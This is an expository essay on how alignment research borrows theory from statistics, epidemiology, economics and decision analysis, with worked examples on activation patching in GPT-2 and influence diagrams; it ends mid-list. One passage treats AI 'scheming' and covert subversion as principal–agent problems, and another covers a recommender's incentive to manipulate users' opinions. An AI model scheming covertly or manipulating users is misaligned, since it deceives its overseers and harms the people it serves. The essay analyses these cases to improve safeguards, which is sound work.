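# When borrowing established academic theory pays off for alignment research

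## Six borrowed theories and how to tell whether one paid off

Alignment research is the work of making artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. It covers several different activities: training language models (the programs behind chatbots, which predict and produce text) on human judgements of their answers, tracing a model's behaviour back to the data that caused it, examining the computations inside a trained network, and working out what a system's training gives it reason to do. The word "alignment" has no settled meaning. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) recommends that researchers who use the word name the thing they want to align and the measure of success.

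Alignment researchers took much of their mathematics from older fields: choice theory, robust statistics, cooperative game theory, Bayesian statistics, epidemiology and decision analysis. Here, *borrowing* means taking a definition, formula or theorem from an established field and applying it to AI systems.

People can borrow a theory without noticing. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define "value". The papers rely on preferences instead, and therefore on revealed preference theory, the economists' idea that an agent's choices show what it values. Smart and colleagues argue that AI researchers have largely adopted this idea without considering alternatives. Their sample probably exaggerates the pattern somewhat, because it comes from papers that cite four well-known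 works, all closely tied to training on human preferences.

### The formula, the theorem and the assumptions

A borrowed theory has three parts: a formula that people calculate, a theorem proving that the calculation gives the right answer or nearly the right one, and the assumptions under which the theorem holds. People can run the calculation with the formula alone, even when the assumptions don't hold.

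A commuter who wants to know how long the bus ride to work may last would commonly average the recorded times, compute their standard deviation (a measure of how far they typically stray from the average), and expect about 95% of rides to fall within two standard deviations of the average. The usual justification is the Central Limit Theorem. When a quantity is the sum of many small, independent contributions, its values come close to a bell curve, and about 95% of a bell curve lies within two standard deviations of its centre. This describes a bus ride fairly well if the delays come from a few dozen traffic lights and passengers.

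Now suppose the commuter has recorded nine rides of 20 minutes and one of 120 minutes, on a day when the police closed a bridge. The average and the standard deviation are both 30 minutes, so the recipe gives a range from minus 30 to 90 minutes. The lower end is impossible, and the upper end leaves out a delay that happened on one day in ten. The arithmetic is correct, but the theorem requires that no single contribution dominate the rest. The delay from the closed bridge did dominate, and the calculation includes no check for that.

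The formula can still be useful when its assumption fails, but the commuter can no longer quote the 95%. Chebyshev's inequality covers the bridge too, because it guarantees that at least 75% of values lie within two standard deviations of the average, whatever the shape of the data. (Nine of the ten rides do.) The commuter can keep the formula and rely on this weaker guarantee, or skip the theorem and count how many of the next hundred rides fall inside the range.

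Philosophers of science study this kind of borrowing as the transfer of models between fields. In *Knowledge Transfer Across Scientific Disciplines*, Humphreys (2019) calls a piece of mathematics with no subject matter of its own a *formal template*, and the premises used to derive it its *construction assumptions*. He argues that using a template in a new field is justified when its construction assumptions hold there. Resemblance between the two fields may suggest where to look, but it doesn't justify using the template. He thinks scientists too readily use stock templates without checking the assumptions.

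In one of his examples, each new member of a network links to existing members in proportion to the links they already have, which produces a few enormous hubs and many members with hardly any links. Researchers have applied this template to citations between journal articles and to the World Wide Web. Other processes can produce the same pattern, so a good fit doesn't establish the cause, and the proportionality assumption itself has to be checked. The physicist Sidney Redner tested it on over a million citations in the journal *Physical Review* and confirmed it for papers with up to a hundred citations. Humphreys found no conclusive evidence for the Web, although that application is widely cited.

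Knuuttila and Loettgers, in *Magnetized Memories*, think that mathematics alone doesn't explain why researchers transfer a model from one field to another. They follow the Ising model, which represents a magnet as a lattice of tiny arrows that point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours. Physicists adapted it to disordered magnets, and in 1982 John Hopfield drew on that work for a neural network model of memory. The equations are strikingly similar at each stage, but they argue that the transfer attracted researchers because the general concept of order arising from many local interactions let them see nerve cells and magnets as instances of one pattern.

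This seems right as history, and it is compatible with Humphreys on justification, because a shared concept can prompt a borrowing that the assumptions then fail to support. Humphreys holds that the borrower needs to know only the new field, but *Model Transfer in Science*, Herfeld's survey of this literature, points to cases in which the borrower had to know the source field too. Borrowers also change what they borrow. Biologists who imported game theory gradually replaced its players, strategies and payoffs with constructions of their own, and *Model Transfer as a Case of Interdisciplinary Research in Science* (Herfeld and Peruzzi, 2026) sketches a taxonomy of such modifications. Each modification is a reason to check the assumptions again, because a theorem about the original formula may not cover the altered one.

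### Six borrowings

In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between A's score and B's score. AI developers use it to train a *reward model*, a network that learns from human comparisons to score a language model's answers.

An influence function predicts how a fitted model changes when one data point gets slightly more or less weight. Researchers can use it to estimate, without retraining the model, which training examples caused a behaviour.

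The Shapley value divides credit for a joint result among its contributors. Each contributor receives the average value it adds across all the orders in which the contributors could have joined.

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Neural networks are such models, and Sumio Watanabe had them in mind when he developed the theory, so it needed the least adaptation of the six.

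Causal mediation analysis separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate step from the rest. Researchers can apply it to a neural network to show how much an internal component contributes to an answer.

An influence diagram is a graph of chance events, decisions and goals. An analyst can use it to work out what a decision maker has reason to observe or control.

| Theory | Source field | Original problem | Early use on neural networks or AI agents | Question it was meant to answer |
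|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model | Choice theory | Ranking items, such as foods in a taste test, from judgements of two at a time | 2017: agents learn video games and simulated movements from people's choices between short clips | Which of two behaviours would people prefer? |
| Influence functions | Robust statistics | How far one bad measurement can move an estimate | 2017: tracing an image classifier's predictions to its training images | Which training examples caused this behaviour? |
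| Shapley values | Cooperative game theory | Dividing the proceeds of a joint venture | 2010s: dividing credit for a prediction among input features, and later among training examples | How much did each input or example contribute? |
| Singular learning theory | Bayesian statistics | How well a model learns when its best parameters are not unique | Around 2000: small layered networks; from 2023: modern deep networks | When does a network's internal structure change during training? |
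| Causal mediation analysis | Epidemiology and social science | How much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate cause | 2020: locating gender bias inside the language model GPT-2 | Which internal components carry a behaviour? |
| Influence diagrams | Decision analysis | Laying out a decision under uncertainty | 2019: analysing the incentives of trained agents | Does its objective give an agent reason to control something it should leave alone? |

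Several of these theories are now part of the ordinary vocabulary of AI research. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, has a chapter on tracing behaviour to training data, a section on causal verification, and an entry in its mathematical appendix for a quantity from singular learning theory. Inclusion in a survey shows that researchers know a theory, but not that it has helped their work.

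### What counts as a payoff

A *payoff* from borrowing a theory can be a tool in routine use, a confirmed prediction that simpler methods miss, or a definition that settles or sharpens a question. Judging a payoff requires a *baseline*, which is the simplest method that does the same job without borrowed theory. The commuter's baseline is to sort a year of ride times and drop the longest and shortest few. Bell curves are worth using only if they do better than that list, or do as well with much less data.

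To show that a tool is in routine use, we need evidence that people with no stake in the theory run the tool repeatedly in their ordinary work and act on the results. A software release or a demonstration by the inventors is not enough. Bradley–Terry models are the clearest candidate among the six, and Smart and colleagues list them among the field's current methods for adjusting language models to human preferences. Routine use is evidence that a tool is convenient and good enough for its users, but it is weak evidence for the tool's assumptions. For example, many people use the two-standard-deviation recipe on data that look like the bus with the closed bridge.

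The standard for a confirmed prediction is higher. Someone must state the prediction before taking the measurement, the measurement must not rely on the theory, and a baseline run on the same cases must do worse. Suppose an influence function identifies a hundred training examples as the main cause of a model's answer. Experimenters can delete those examples, retrain the model and check whether the answer changes by the predicted amount. A natural baseline is to pick the hundred examples whose wording most resembles the answer. If the prediction is correct but deleting the baseline's examples changes the answer just as much, borrowing the theory has not helped, at least for that job.

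Clarifying definitions are the hardest to judge, because almost any definition seems clarifying to the person who proposes it. The evidence should be that the definition gives a definite answer to a question on which researchers disagreed or talked past one another, and that people other than its proposers can use that answer. Herfeld describes an account of scientific progress that would include such definitions, since it counts a borrowed model as useful if it proposes or refines problems as well as if it solves them. That standard is generous, so a reasonable way to rule out mere renaming is to ask what someone can now predict, refute or decide that they could not before.

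### Why fame is a poor guide

Citation counts are the easiest evidence to collect but among the least informative, because authors cite a theory not only to use it but also to criticise it, acknowledge it in passing or satisfy a reviewer. Smart and colleagues met a similar problem when they narrowed 576 papers citing their four starting works to a sample of 94. They discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in a cursory way, though limited time also kept the number down. They treated citation counts as a weak proxy for quality, which seems about right.

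Elegance can mislead in a different way, and the standard example is catastrophe theory. The French mathematician René Thom developed it in the 1960s and 1970s to classify the ways in which a smooth change in conditions can produce a sudden jump. It became popular enough that Salvador Dalí based a painting on it, and enthusiasts hoped to predict the dates of stock market crashes and civil wars. *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (Sussmann and Zahler, 1978) examines a catastrophe model of war and argues that many such models only restate the fact that discontinuities exist. A reader who already knew that wars can break out suddenly learned nothing more from the model. The fault lay in how the theory was applied, not in Thom's mathematics. Economists later dropped the theory almost entirely, perhaps including some parts worth keeping, so its popularity was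 a poor measure of its usefulness while it was in fashion and perhaps afterward too.

Any list of well-known borrowings, including the six above, also underrepresents failures, because a researcher who spends four months finding that a theorem does not apply will usually move on without publishing. Herfeld notes that the philosophers, too, have mostly studied successful transfers and have no systematic account of what makes one fail.

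Counting only the borrowings that left a visible record could greatly overstate the success rate. Suppose researchers attempted sixty borrowings, six left enough papers for anyone to find, and four of those six paid off. The visible cases give a success rate of two in three, but if the other fifty-four came to nothing, the true rate is one in fifteen. Nobody knows the real figures for alignment research, so a funder cannot use the six cases to estimate the odds that the next proposal will pay off.

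The bias also affects explanations of success. All six borrowings rest on respected theorems, but presumably so did most of the ones that failed, and a feature the six share may not be why they survived. Comparisons within a single case are safer. If influence functions predict well on one type of model and badly on another, the theory's fame cannot explain the difference, because it is the same for both.

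### The complaint that alignment researchers reinvent things

Academics in neighbouring fields have long complained that alignment researchers borrow too little and coin new terms for problems that others named and partly solved years ago. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) make a recent version of this complaint in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. Economists call it a principal–agent problem when one party delegates work to another who knows more and wants something different. They distinguish hidden action (an employee slacks unobserved) from hidden information (a seller knows that a used car is faulty). Rauba and colleagues argue that "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals of its own, has this structure. In their view, mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules and incentives, already defines what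 recent terms such as "covert subversion" and "deferred subversion" describe, and also supplies remedies.

In their example, the owner of a gold mine cannot see how hard the miner works. Under a fixed wage, the miner slacks off and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. If the owner pays a bonus only when the miner finds a good deposit, the miner works hard and expected profit rises to about $1,433.

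The history of neural network research gives the complaint some support. Barez and colleagues describe early work on the internals of networks as coming from separate communities that asked related questions and sometimes used similar techniques. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a model's internal activity into recognisable features, build directly on decades of work on sparse coding. Machine learning researchers were writing about "entangled" representations by 2012, and some years later AI safety researchers took up a closely related problem under the names "polysemanticity" and "superposition". A newcomer who searches for one set of terms will miss much of the literature that uses the other. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of work from many disciplines, identifies translating ideas between domains as the main barrier to cooperation.

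But the existing results often do not fit. Most principal–agent models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Developers worry that a capable system will find a harmful action nobody foresaw, and a model with that assumption rules out this danger from the start. The standard models also assume that someone can enforce the contract, and they rarely consider an agent more capable than its principal. In the gold mine example, the owner takes the miner's wishes as given and pays accordingly, but training an AI system may change what it pursues, so it is unclear what would correspond to the bonus. Formal verification has a similar problem. Its methods prove that a program meets a written specification, and nobody has yet written one for "does not manipulate its users".

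The two sides are partly talking about different things. The complaint is strong where an older field has a working method for nearly the same object, as with sparse coding, and where looking up the existing terms would take an afternoon. The reply is strong where someone wants to rely on a theorem. A researcher could reasonably borrow the distinction between hidden action and hidden information from economics without using the theorems about optimal contracts.

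Experimenters could test whether borrowing even that much would help. Rauba and colleagues propose that better monitoring, or feedback based on outcomes, can reduce hidden action, while an agent that misrepresents what kind of agent it is calls for stronger screening and evaluation. If they are right, the economists' distinction between these two problems should predict which safeguard works on which form of scheming. The baseline for comparison is a developer who doesn't know the distinction and applies both safeguards to everything.

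## Check that the theory's inputs are available: causal mediation and influence diagrams

Checking whether a formula's inputs exist usually takes less work than checking a theorem, so it makes sense to do it first. The commuter's recipe needs only a list of ride times, but causal mediation analysis and influence diagrams need a *causal graph*, a drawing in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second.

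For a neural network, the program supplies the graph, and an experimenter can overwrite any value in it. To analyze an AI agent's incentives, an analyst has to draw the graph and state what the agent is pursuing. This difference probably explains why causal mediation became a standard laboratory tool while influence diagrams have mainly helped people reason about designs.

### Direct and indirect effects

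*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which also affects the disease or changes how well the drug works. The drug's total effect is the difference in recovery between treating patients and not treating them. The *indirect effect* is the part that passes through the aspirin, and the *direct effect* is the part that doesn't. A manufacturer who wants to remove the headaches needs to know the direct effect, because fewer patients would take aspirin without them.

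Pearl defines both effects by imaginary experiments. For the direct effect, a doctor gives a patient the drug but holds aspirin at the amount the patient would have taken without it. For the indirect effect, the doctor withholds the drug but gives the patient as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. Each experiment requires knowing how much aspirin the patient would have taken in a situation that didn't happen. In the second experiment, the doctor can only learn this amount by giving the drug, and then the patient is no longer untreated.

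Randomising the treatment doesn't solve this, as Robins and Greenland (1992) showed in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*. Even a crossover trial, in which every patient spends time on and off the drug, cannot separate the two effects without special assumptions. Such a trial never includes the mixed condition, in which a patient goes without the drug but takes the aspirin it would have prompted.

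Epidemiologists therefore fill the gap with assumptions about the causal graph. *Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation?*, a study of cardiac arrest, splits the benefit of bystander resuscitation into the part that comes from restarting circulation before the patient reaches hospital and any remaining part. The split is valid only if the researchers have measured every common cause of any two of resuscitation, restored circulation and the patient's outcome, and if resuscitation itself doesn't affect any common cause of restored circulation and the outcome.

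That last condition fails for the heart's initial rhythm because responders record it after compressions have begun, and the compressions may already have changed it. The study acknowledges this and presents its rhythm-adjusted results as a conservative lower bound. Medical researchers commonly admit to such problems. The trial protocol *Investigating the Mechanisms of Graded Sensorimotor Precision Training in Adults* calls the assumptions "strong and untestable", and *Mediated probabilities of causation* notes that nobody can enforce one version of that last condition, even in a randomised experiment.

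### Why the calculation is easier in a neural network

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied Pearl's definitions to GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, to find which parts of the model carry gender bias. After the words "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of about 22.4% and "he" about 3.1%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. The total effect of the replacement, measured as a proportional change, was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

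To find how much of this passes through one neuron, they ran the model on the sentence about the man and recorded the neuron's output. Then they ran it on the sentence about the nurse, replacing that neuron's output with the recorded value and changing nothing else. The resulting change in the ratio is Pearl's indirect effect, with the neuron in the place of the aspirin. Researchers now call this procedure *activation patching*.

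Vig and colleagues also patched attention heads, the components that move information between words. On sentences where a pronoun could refer to either of two people, patching ten heads in the smallest standard version of GPT-2 had as much effect as patching all 144. Most of the effect came from the middle layers. A copy of the model with random parameters showed no such pattern, so the pattern came from training.

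Nearly all the epidemiologists' difficulties disappear in a neural network. Vig and colleagues could run the same sentence repeatedly under any condition, so they could do the experiment that no doctor can perform by running the program once more. Unmeasured common causes can't mislead them either. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) writes a small network as a causal model in three lines: the first layer is a function of the input, the second layer is a function of the first, and the output is a function of the second. The model has no other variables, and no randomness once the input is fixed.

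The condition that failed in the cardiac arrest study also fails in GPT-2, for practically every component. Each layer adds its results to a running total, which later layers take as input. The model's input affects this total, and the total affects both the component under study and, by a route around the component, the final answer. In medicine this would make the indirect effect impossible to estimate from ordinary data, but it does little harm in a network because the experimenter can compute the mixed condition directly instead of having to estimate the effect.

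| Input | Patients | Neural network | AI agent's incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graph | Researchers propose it from background knowledge | The program specifies it | An analyst draws it, partly from the system's design |
| Same case under different conditions | Rarely possible | Run the same prompt again | Possible in a simulator, if simulated people react as real ones do |
| Control over the intermediate step | Sometimes, for instance by prescribing aspirin | Overwrite a value in memory | Sometimes, in a simulator |
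| Outcome to be explained | Recovery | A score computed from the model's output | The agent's objective, which may differ from the one its developers wrote |

Researchers can set a neuron to any value, but the result may be a state that no real input would produce. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily patching causes this. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its natural states fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). One sentence puts the layer at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1). Patching the second neuron's value from the second sentence into the first gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from its centre.

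Grant and colleagues found such shifts in three common kinds of intervention on real models. A shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can switch on pathways that normal inputs never use, and those pathways may happen to produce the behaviour the experimenter hoped to see. Their examples of harmful shifts are artificial, so it is still unclear how often such shifts mislead people who study large models.

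The experimenter must also choose the prompts. A patching result is an average over some population of prompts, and Asiaee complains that researchers usually report it as a single number with no margin of error. For a score between 0 and 1, the simplest bound Asiaee uses requires 738 randomly drawn tests to get within 0.05 of the true average with 95% confidence. This is easy to fix because prompts are easy to get. The choice of what to compare each prompt with matters much more.

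### The assumption that did not come free

Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects of attention heads added up to nearly the total effect. They called this surprising for such a non-linear model, and noted that it required an additional condition of no interaction. An *interaction effect* is the part of a component's measured effect that depends on the state of the rest of the network, and it remains even when researchers have full access to the network.

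*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens when the condition fails. It compares a *clean* prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, with a *corrupted* prompt, which changes something relevant. For each component there are four possible runs: the clean prompt alone, the corrupted prompt alone, and each prompt with the component's output taken from the run on the other prompt. The paper then defines three quantities.

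- The *natural indirect effect* is the drop in the score when the experimenter corrupts the component during a clean run. This is what most researchers now measure.
- The *pure indirect effect* is the rise in the score when the experimenter restores the component during a corrupted run.
- The *interaction* is the natural indirect effect minus the pure one. Written out, it is the clean score plus the corrupted score, minus the scores of the two mixed runs.

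Suppose the score is 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it doesn't, and the component has a backup that can do the same job. Corrupting the component in a clean run has a measured effect of 0 because the backup still works, even though restoring the component alone in a corrupted run brings back the answer. If the answer instead needs two components together, corrupting either one has a measured effect of 1, even though restoring only one doesn't bring back the answer.

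| Case | Clean | Clean, component corrupted | Corrupted, component restored | Corrupted | Natural (measured) effect | Pure effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The component has a backup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Two components are both needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Two components each add half | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |

The measured effect equals the pure effect only in the last row. A researcher who ranks components by measured effect would discard the one with a backup as irrelevant. If the goal was to stop the model from doing something, the discarded component could keep doing it after the researcher disabled all the others.

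Let *m* be the component's output and *b* the output of everything else, with both going from 0 on the corrupted prompt to 1 on the clean one. The score is *m* + *b* − *mb* in the backup case and *mb* in the case where both are needed. Here the interaction is the coefficient of *mb*, which is −1 in the backup case and +1 in the other. If either *m* or *b* moved only a tenth as far, the interaction would be a tenth as large. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the general version for networks with smooth operations, where *m* and *b* are lists of numbers and an average of the score's second derivatives replaces the coefficient. The interaction is small if the prompts barely differ or if the later layers respond almost linearly.

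The natural and pure effects should therefore agree when the clean and corrupted prompts are nearly identical, and may disagree when they are not. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in several models by each effect and computed the rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.996 on a grammar task where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, and 0.603 on prompts from the gender bias study.

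The correlation was much lower on a task called indirect object identification, in which the model reads something like "After Ana and Ben had lunch, Ben gave the bill to" and should continue with "Ana". In the smallest GPT-2, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names, but 0.509 when the corrupted prompt had no repeated name. With no repeated name, the correlation in the larger GPT-2 medium was only 0.15. At 0.15, a list of the most important heads depends mostly on which of the two effects the researcher computed.

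One head in the smallest GPT-2 shows how large the error can be. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the right name's probability and the wrong name's. On its own, the head raises this score by 2.575, more than any other head. Its interaction with the rest of the network contributes −2.281, so its measured effect is only 0.294, and it falls from first place to twelfth. Four known backup heads rank between 4th and 12th by their effects on their own, but between 15th and 128th by their measured effects.

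Ranking by the pure effect instead doesn't solve the problem. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name have almost no pure effect, because they have nothing to detect on a prompt without a repeated name. Earlier researchers had assigned 26 heads to this task. All nine rank in the top 26 by measured effect, but only one does by pure effect.

The sign of the interaction only partly indicates what a component does. All four of these backup heads have negative interactions, as the toy case predicts. But for three of them, disabling the main heads that copy the name changes their effects by at most 0.02, so those three interact mainly with something other than the heads they were supposed to back up. To find out what, researchers have to disable components in pairs or groups. With 144 heads, there are 10,296 pairs and too many larger groups to test them all.

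Disabling a group of heads can also have effects that measuring single heads would give a researcher no reason to expect. Disabling the 26 heads assigned to the task lowers the score by 4.75, but disabling all 144 lowers it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the 26 are working but push towards the wrong name when the 26 are disabled.

### What the source field already knew

Epidemiologists Robins and Greenland described this problem in 1992, long before anyone patched a language model. They wrote that when an exposure and an intermediate variable interact to cause disease, even a trial that randomises both cannot separate direct from indirect effects. They suggested using such a trial to answer the more modest question of how much of the disease caused by the exposure could be prevented by controlling the intermediate variable.

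Pearl's paper includes a case where both parts are needed. He imagines a patient who takes aspirin only if given a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing, his definitions make the direct and indirect effects both zero, although the treatment cures the patient. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a similar example from a later book by Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug first activates proteins and then needs them to attack the disease.

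By 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele had published the three-way division into direct, indirect and interactive effects that Vaidyanathan and colleagues use. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that the interaction is worth studying for its own sake. In their simplified account, acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation leads to cancer only while the reflux continues, because otherwise the inflammation heals. Radiation that damages the gonads can cause infertility long after the exposure ends. Both are indirect effects, but only the reflux case depends on interaction, and a doctor would want to know which kind a patient has.

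Vig and colleagues repeated this warning in a footnote that cites earlier work by VanderWeele, and their own results showed that it mattered. In the smallest GPT-2, the separate effects of all the neurons summed to 4.0, while patching all of them together had an effect of 112.3, which they reported as synergy between neurons.

Part of that gap may come from measuring bias as a ratio. If a hundred neurons each raised the ratio by 5%, adding their separate effects would give a ratio 6 times as large, but together they would make it about 131 times as large. The same neurons would show no interaction if the researchers measured the logarithm of the ratio instead. Whether components interact therefore depends partly on the scale of the score, which the experimenter must also supply.

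The name of the borrowed quantity also changed its meaning along the way. What Pearl and Vig and colleagues call the natural indirect effect is what Vaidyanathan and colleagues, following VanderWeele, call the pure indirect effect. Most researchers now corrupt components in a clean run instead of making the change in the other direction, so they compute a different quantity from the one in the 2020 paper, often under the same name. (Why such conditions tend to drop out of later papers is a question for the section on unstated assumptions.)

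### What causal mediation has yielded

Researchers routinely use activation patching. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe it and its derivatives as the standard tools for deciding which components matter, and Grant and colleagues note that researchers who find features by other means often use interventions to check them. Both groups criticize the method, which makes their accounts of its popularity more credible.

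It's less clear how much of this depends on the borrowed theory. Replacing part of a system and watching what happens is an obvious way to study any machine, and an engineer could invent patching without having heard of epidemiology. Without needing Pearl's definitions, earlier researchers found the backup heads by disabling whole groups of heads, and others explained the different results from the two directions of patching by comparing components to AND and OR gates.

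The theory defines exactly what the experimenter has measured. It distinguishes two effects that many people had treated as one, and gives a formula for the difference between them and the conditions under which it will be small. The formula also matters for benchmarks. Some researchers test their methods on small networks that a program called Tracr builds to follow known rules. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 of these and found essentially no interaction in 99, because the networks keep their variables separate. A method that works on those 99 has not been tested on interaction, which is the main difficulty in real networks.

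Borrowing the theory seems to have provided useful definitions as well as a tool. I would not count it as a confirmed prediction that simpler methods miss, because researchers already knew about the best-studied backup heads when the interaction formula was introduced.

### Influence diagrams: a graph that someone has to draw

Decision analysts use influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) instead uses them to predict what a trained AI system has reason to do. Each diagram contains a decision, one or more utilities that the agent maximises, and the other relevant variables, with arrows showing the causal relations.

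They define an *instrumental control incentive* by supposing that an agent makes an optimal decision, but a variable takes the value it would have had under some different decision. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on that variable if this changes the expected utility for every optimal way of deciding. In Pearl's terms, this change is an indirect effect of the decision on the utility through the variable, so the two borrowings share a definition.

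The test requires a diagram but no numbers. A diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to a utility. Without that chain, no agent that fits the diagram has the incentive, however strong the arrows are. If the chain exists, at least one choice of strengths produces the incentive, but the real system's strengths may differ, so it may not have the incentive.

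For example, a system might recommend posts and receive a reward for every click. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence what the user clicks. This path passes the test, so the system may have an incentive to change those opinions. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but no arrow leads from the posts to them, so the system has no incentive to control them.

Suppose a user clicks on 30% of posts, and showing them angry posts would raise this to 40% by changing their opinions. The best policy for clicks is to show angry posts. If an experimenter kept the angry posts but gave the user the opinions that calm posts would have produced, clicks would fall back to 30%. Because this changes the utility, there is an incentive to influence the user's opinions.

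Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for *predicted* clicks instead, using a separately trained model of what the user liked at the start. Both kinds of post now earn a reward of 30%, whatever happens to the user's opinions. This removes the causal path through opinions, but the system is still rewarded for choosing posts that the original user would like.

The redesign works only if the predictions describe the original user. If engineers train the predictor on people who have just read several angry posts in a row, it may learn that such people click more, and the reward will again depend on changing opinions. To avoid this, Everitt and colleagues suggest training the predictor on clicks on posts offered one at a time.

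### What the diagram leaves out

Developers can draw some arrows from the system's design, because they know which data the recommender receives and how they calculate its reward. But they can't learn from the code whether angry posts change people's opinions, which requires evidence about people. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires known causal relations and cannot compare the strength of different incentives.

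Leaving an arrow out of the diagram can reverse the conclusion. In another of their examples, a university predicts applicants' grades from gender and high school. They assume that race affects which school a student attends and that gender has no effect on grades. Under these assumptions, the predictor has an incentive to respond to race, through the school, but not to gender. If gender did affect grades in that population, the diagram would need another arrow, and the predictor would have an incentive to use gender as well.

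A system can also have an effect that it has no incentive to cause. In the example with numbers, the redesigned recommender earns the same reward from calm and angry posts, so it may still show the angry ones, which would change the user's opinions. A developer who wants opinions to stay as they are needs to measure them or penalise the change.

The larger difficulty is that the theorem concerns an agent that chooses optimally for the utility in the diagram, but developers know only the reward they used in training. A trained system may pursue something that was only correlated with that reward, such as keeping people on the site. The correct diagram for that system has a different utility and may still contain the path through opinions. An imperfectly trained system may also fail to discover a manipulation that would increase its utility, even though the diagram allows it.

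Experiments could recover part of the missing information. A developer could train one recommender in a simulator where posts change opinions and another where opinions stay fixed, then compare which posts they recommend. If their policies differ, the first recommender was probably responding to its influence on users. But the result would depend on how realistic the simulated users were, and the same behaviour could fit several objectives.

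The benefit of influence diagrams so far is a sharper definition. It is easy to confuse whether a system would benefit if a variable changed with whether it can benefit by changing that variable. The path test checks the second for a stated design. This is useful while developers are still choosing a reward, because they can inspect and change most of what the diagram describes. Careful thought would probably give the same answer for a diagram as small as the recommender's, so the theorem should matter more for systems with many variables.

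The 2021 paper gives modest evidence of wider use. Everitt and colleagues mention an open-source program for working with the diagrams and list six earlier papers that apply them to problems such as interrupting an agent or stopping it from tampering with its reward. Four of the six share an author with the 2021 paper. Everitt and colleagues support the redesign of the recommender with a proof and an example, but do not test whether a trained recommender leaves people's opinions alone.

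## Check a convexity assumption: influence functions

Developers have everything they need to calculate an influence function for a neural network: the training examples, the trained parameters and a program that computes the *loss*, the number that training tries to reduce. But the usual proof of the theorem behind the formula assumes that the loss is *convex*, meaning that it curves upward everywhere and has no separate valleys. A deep network's loss isn't convex. Researchers used the formula on networks anyway and took years to work out what it estimates there.

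### The formula in three steps

Hampel (1974) used the influence function, essentially the derivative of an estimate with respect to the data, to study how small departures from a statistical model affect an estimate. A single extreme measurement can move the average far from the rest of the data but hardly moves the median, so a statistician may choose the median. Other statisticians used the same idea to find which data points a result depended on. *Training data attribution* is the same search applied to the much larger set of examples used to train a model.

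The average of 1, 2 and 6 is enough to derive the formula. Let the model have one parameter, θ, and let the loss on each example be half its squared distance from θ. The average loss is then lowest at θ = 3. To predict what happens without the 6:

1. **Reweight one example.** Add a small multiple ε of the 6's loss to the average loss. Removing the 6 corresponds to ε = −1/3, because each example supplies a third of the average.
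2. **Require the gradient to stay zero.** The gradient is the slope of the loss, and at a minimum it is zero. It was θ − 3 before the reweighting and is now (θ − 3) + ε(θ − 6).
3. **Solve for the shift.** For small ε, θ is still close to 3, so the added term is about −3ε. To cancel it, θ must rise by 3ε.

With ε = −1/3, θ should fall by 1, from 3 to 2. The true average of 1 and 2 is 1.5.

In a model with many parameters, the example's gradient *g* is a list of slopes, and the *curvature* (or Hessian) *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. *H* measures how steeply the loss rises in each direction. The same steps give a parameter shift of about −ε*H*⁻¹*g*. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the loss on a test question predicts how that loss changes.

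The error of 0.5 arises because the formula holds the curvature at 1, while deleting one of the three examples removes a third of it. The true shift is therefore 1.5 times the predicted one. With a thousand examples, the factor would be about 1.001. Non-convexity can't explain the error, because this loss is convex.

Even in ordinary regression, the effect of deleting a data point can be a misleading guide to the effect of slightly changing its weight. In *Assessment of Local Influence*, Cook (1986) compared two data points whose deletion would change the fit equally. By his measure, one was almost 400 times as sensitive as the other to a small change in weight. Reducing the less sensitive point's weight hardly affects the fit until the weight is close to zero. Cook also suspected that Hampel's construction hindered the search for influential data more than it helped.

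### What the proof assumes and how networks violate it

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the formula to modern machine learning and stated its assumptions openly. The derivation needs three of them:

- The loss has one minimum, so that "the parameters after retraining" has a definite meaning.
- Training has reached that minimum, so that no gradient is left over before the reweighting.
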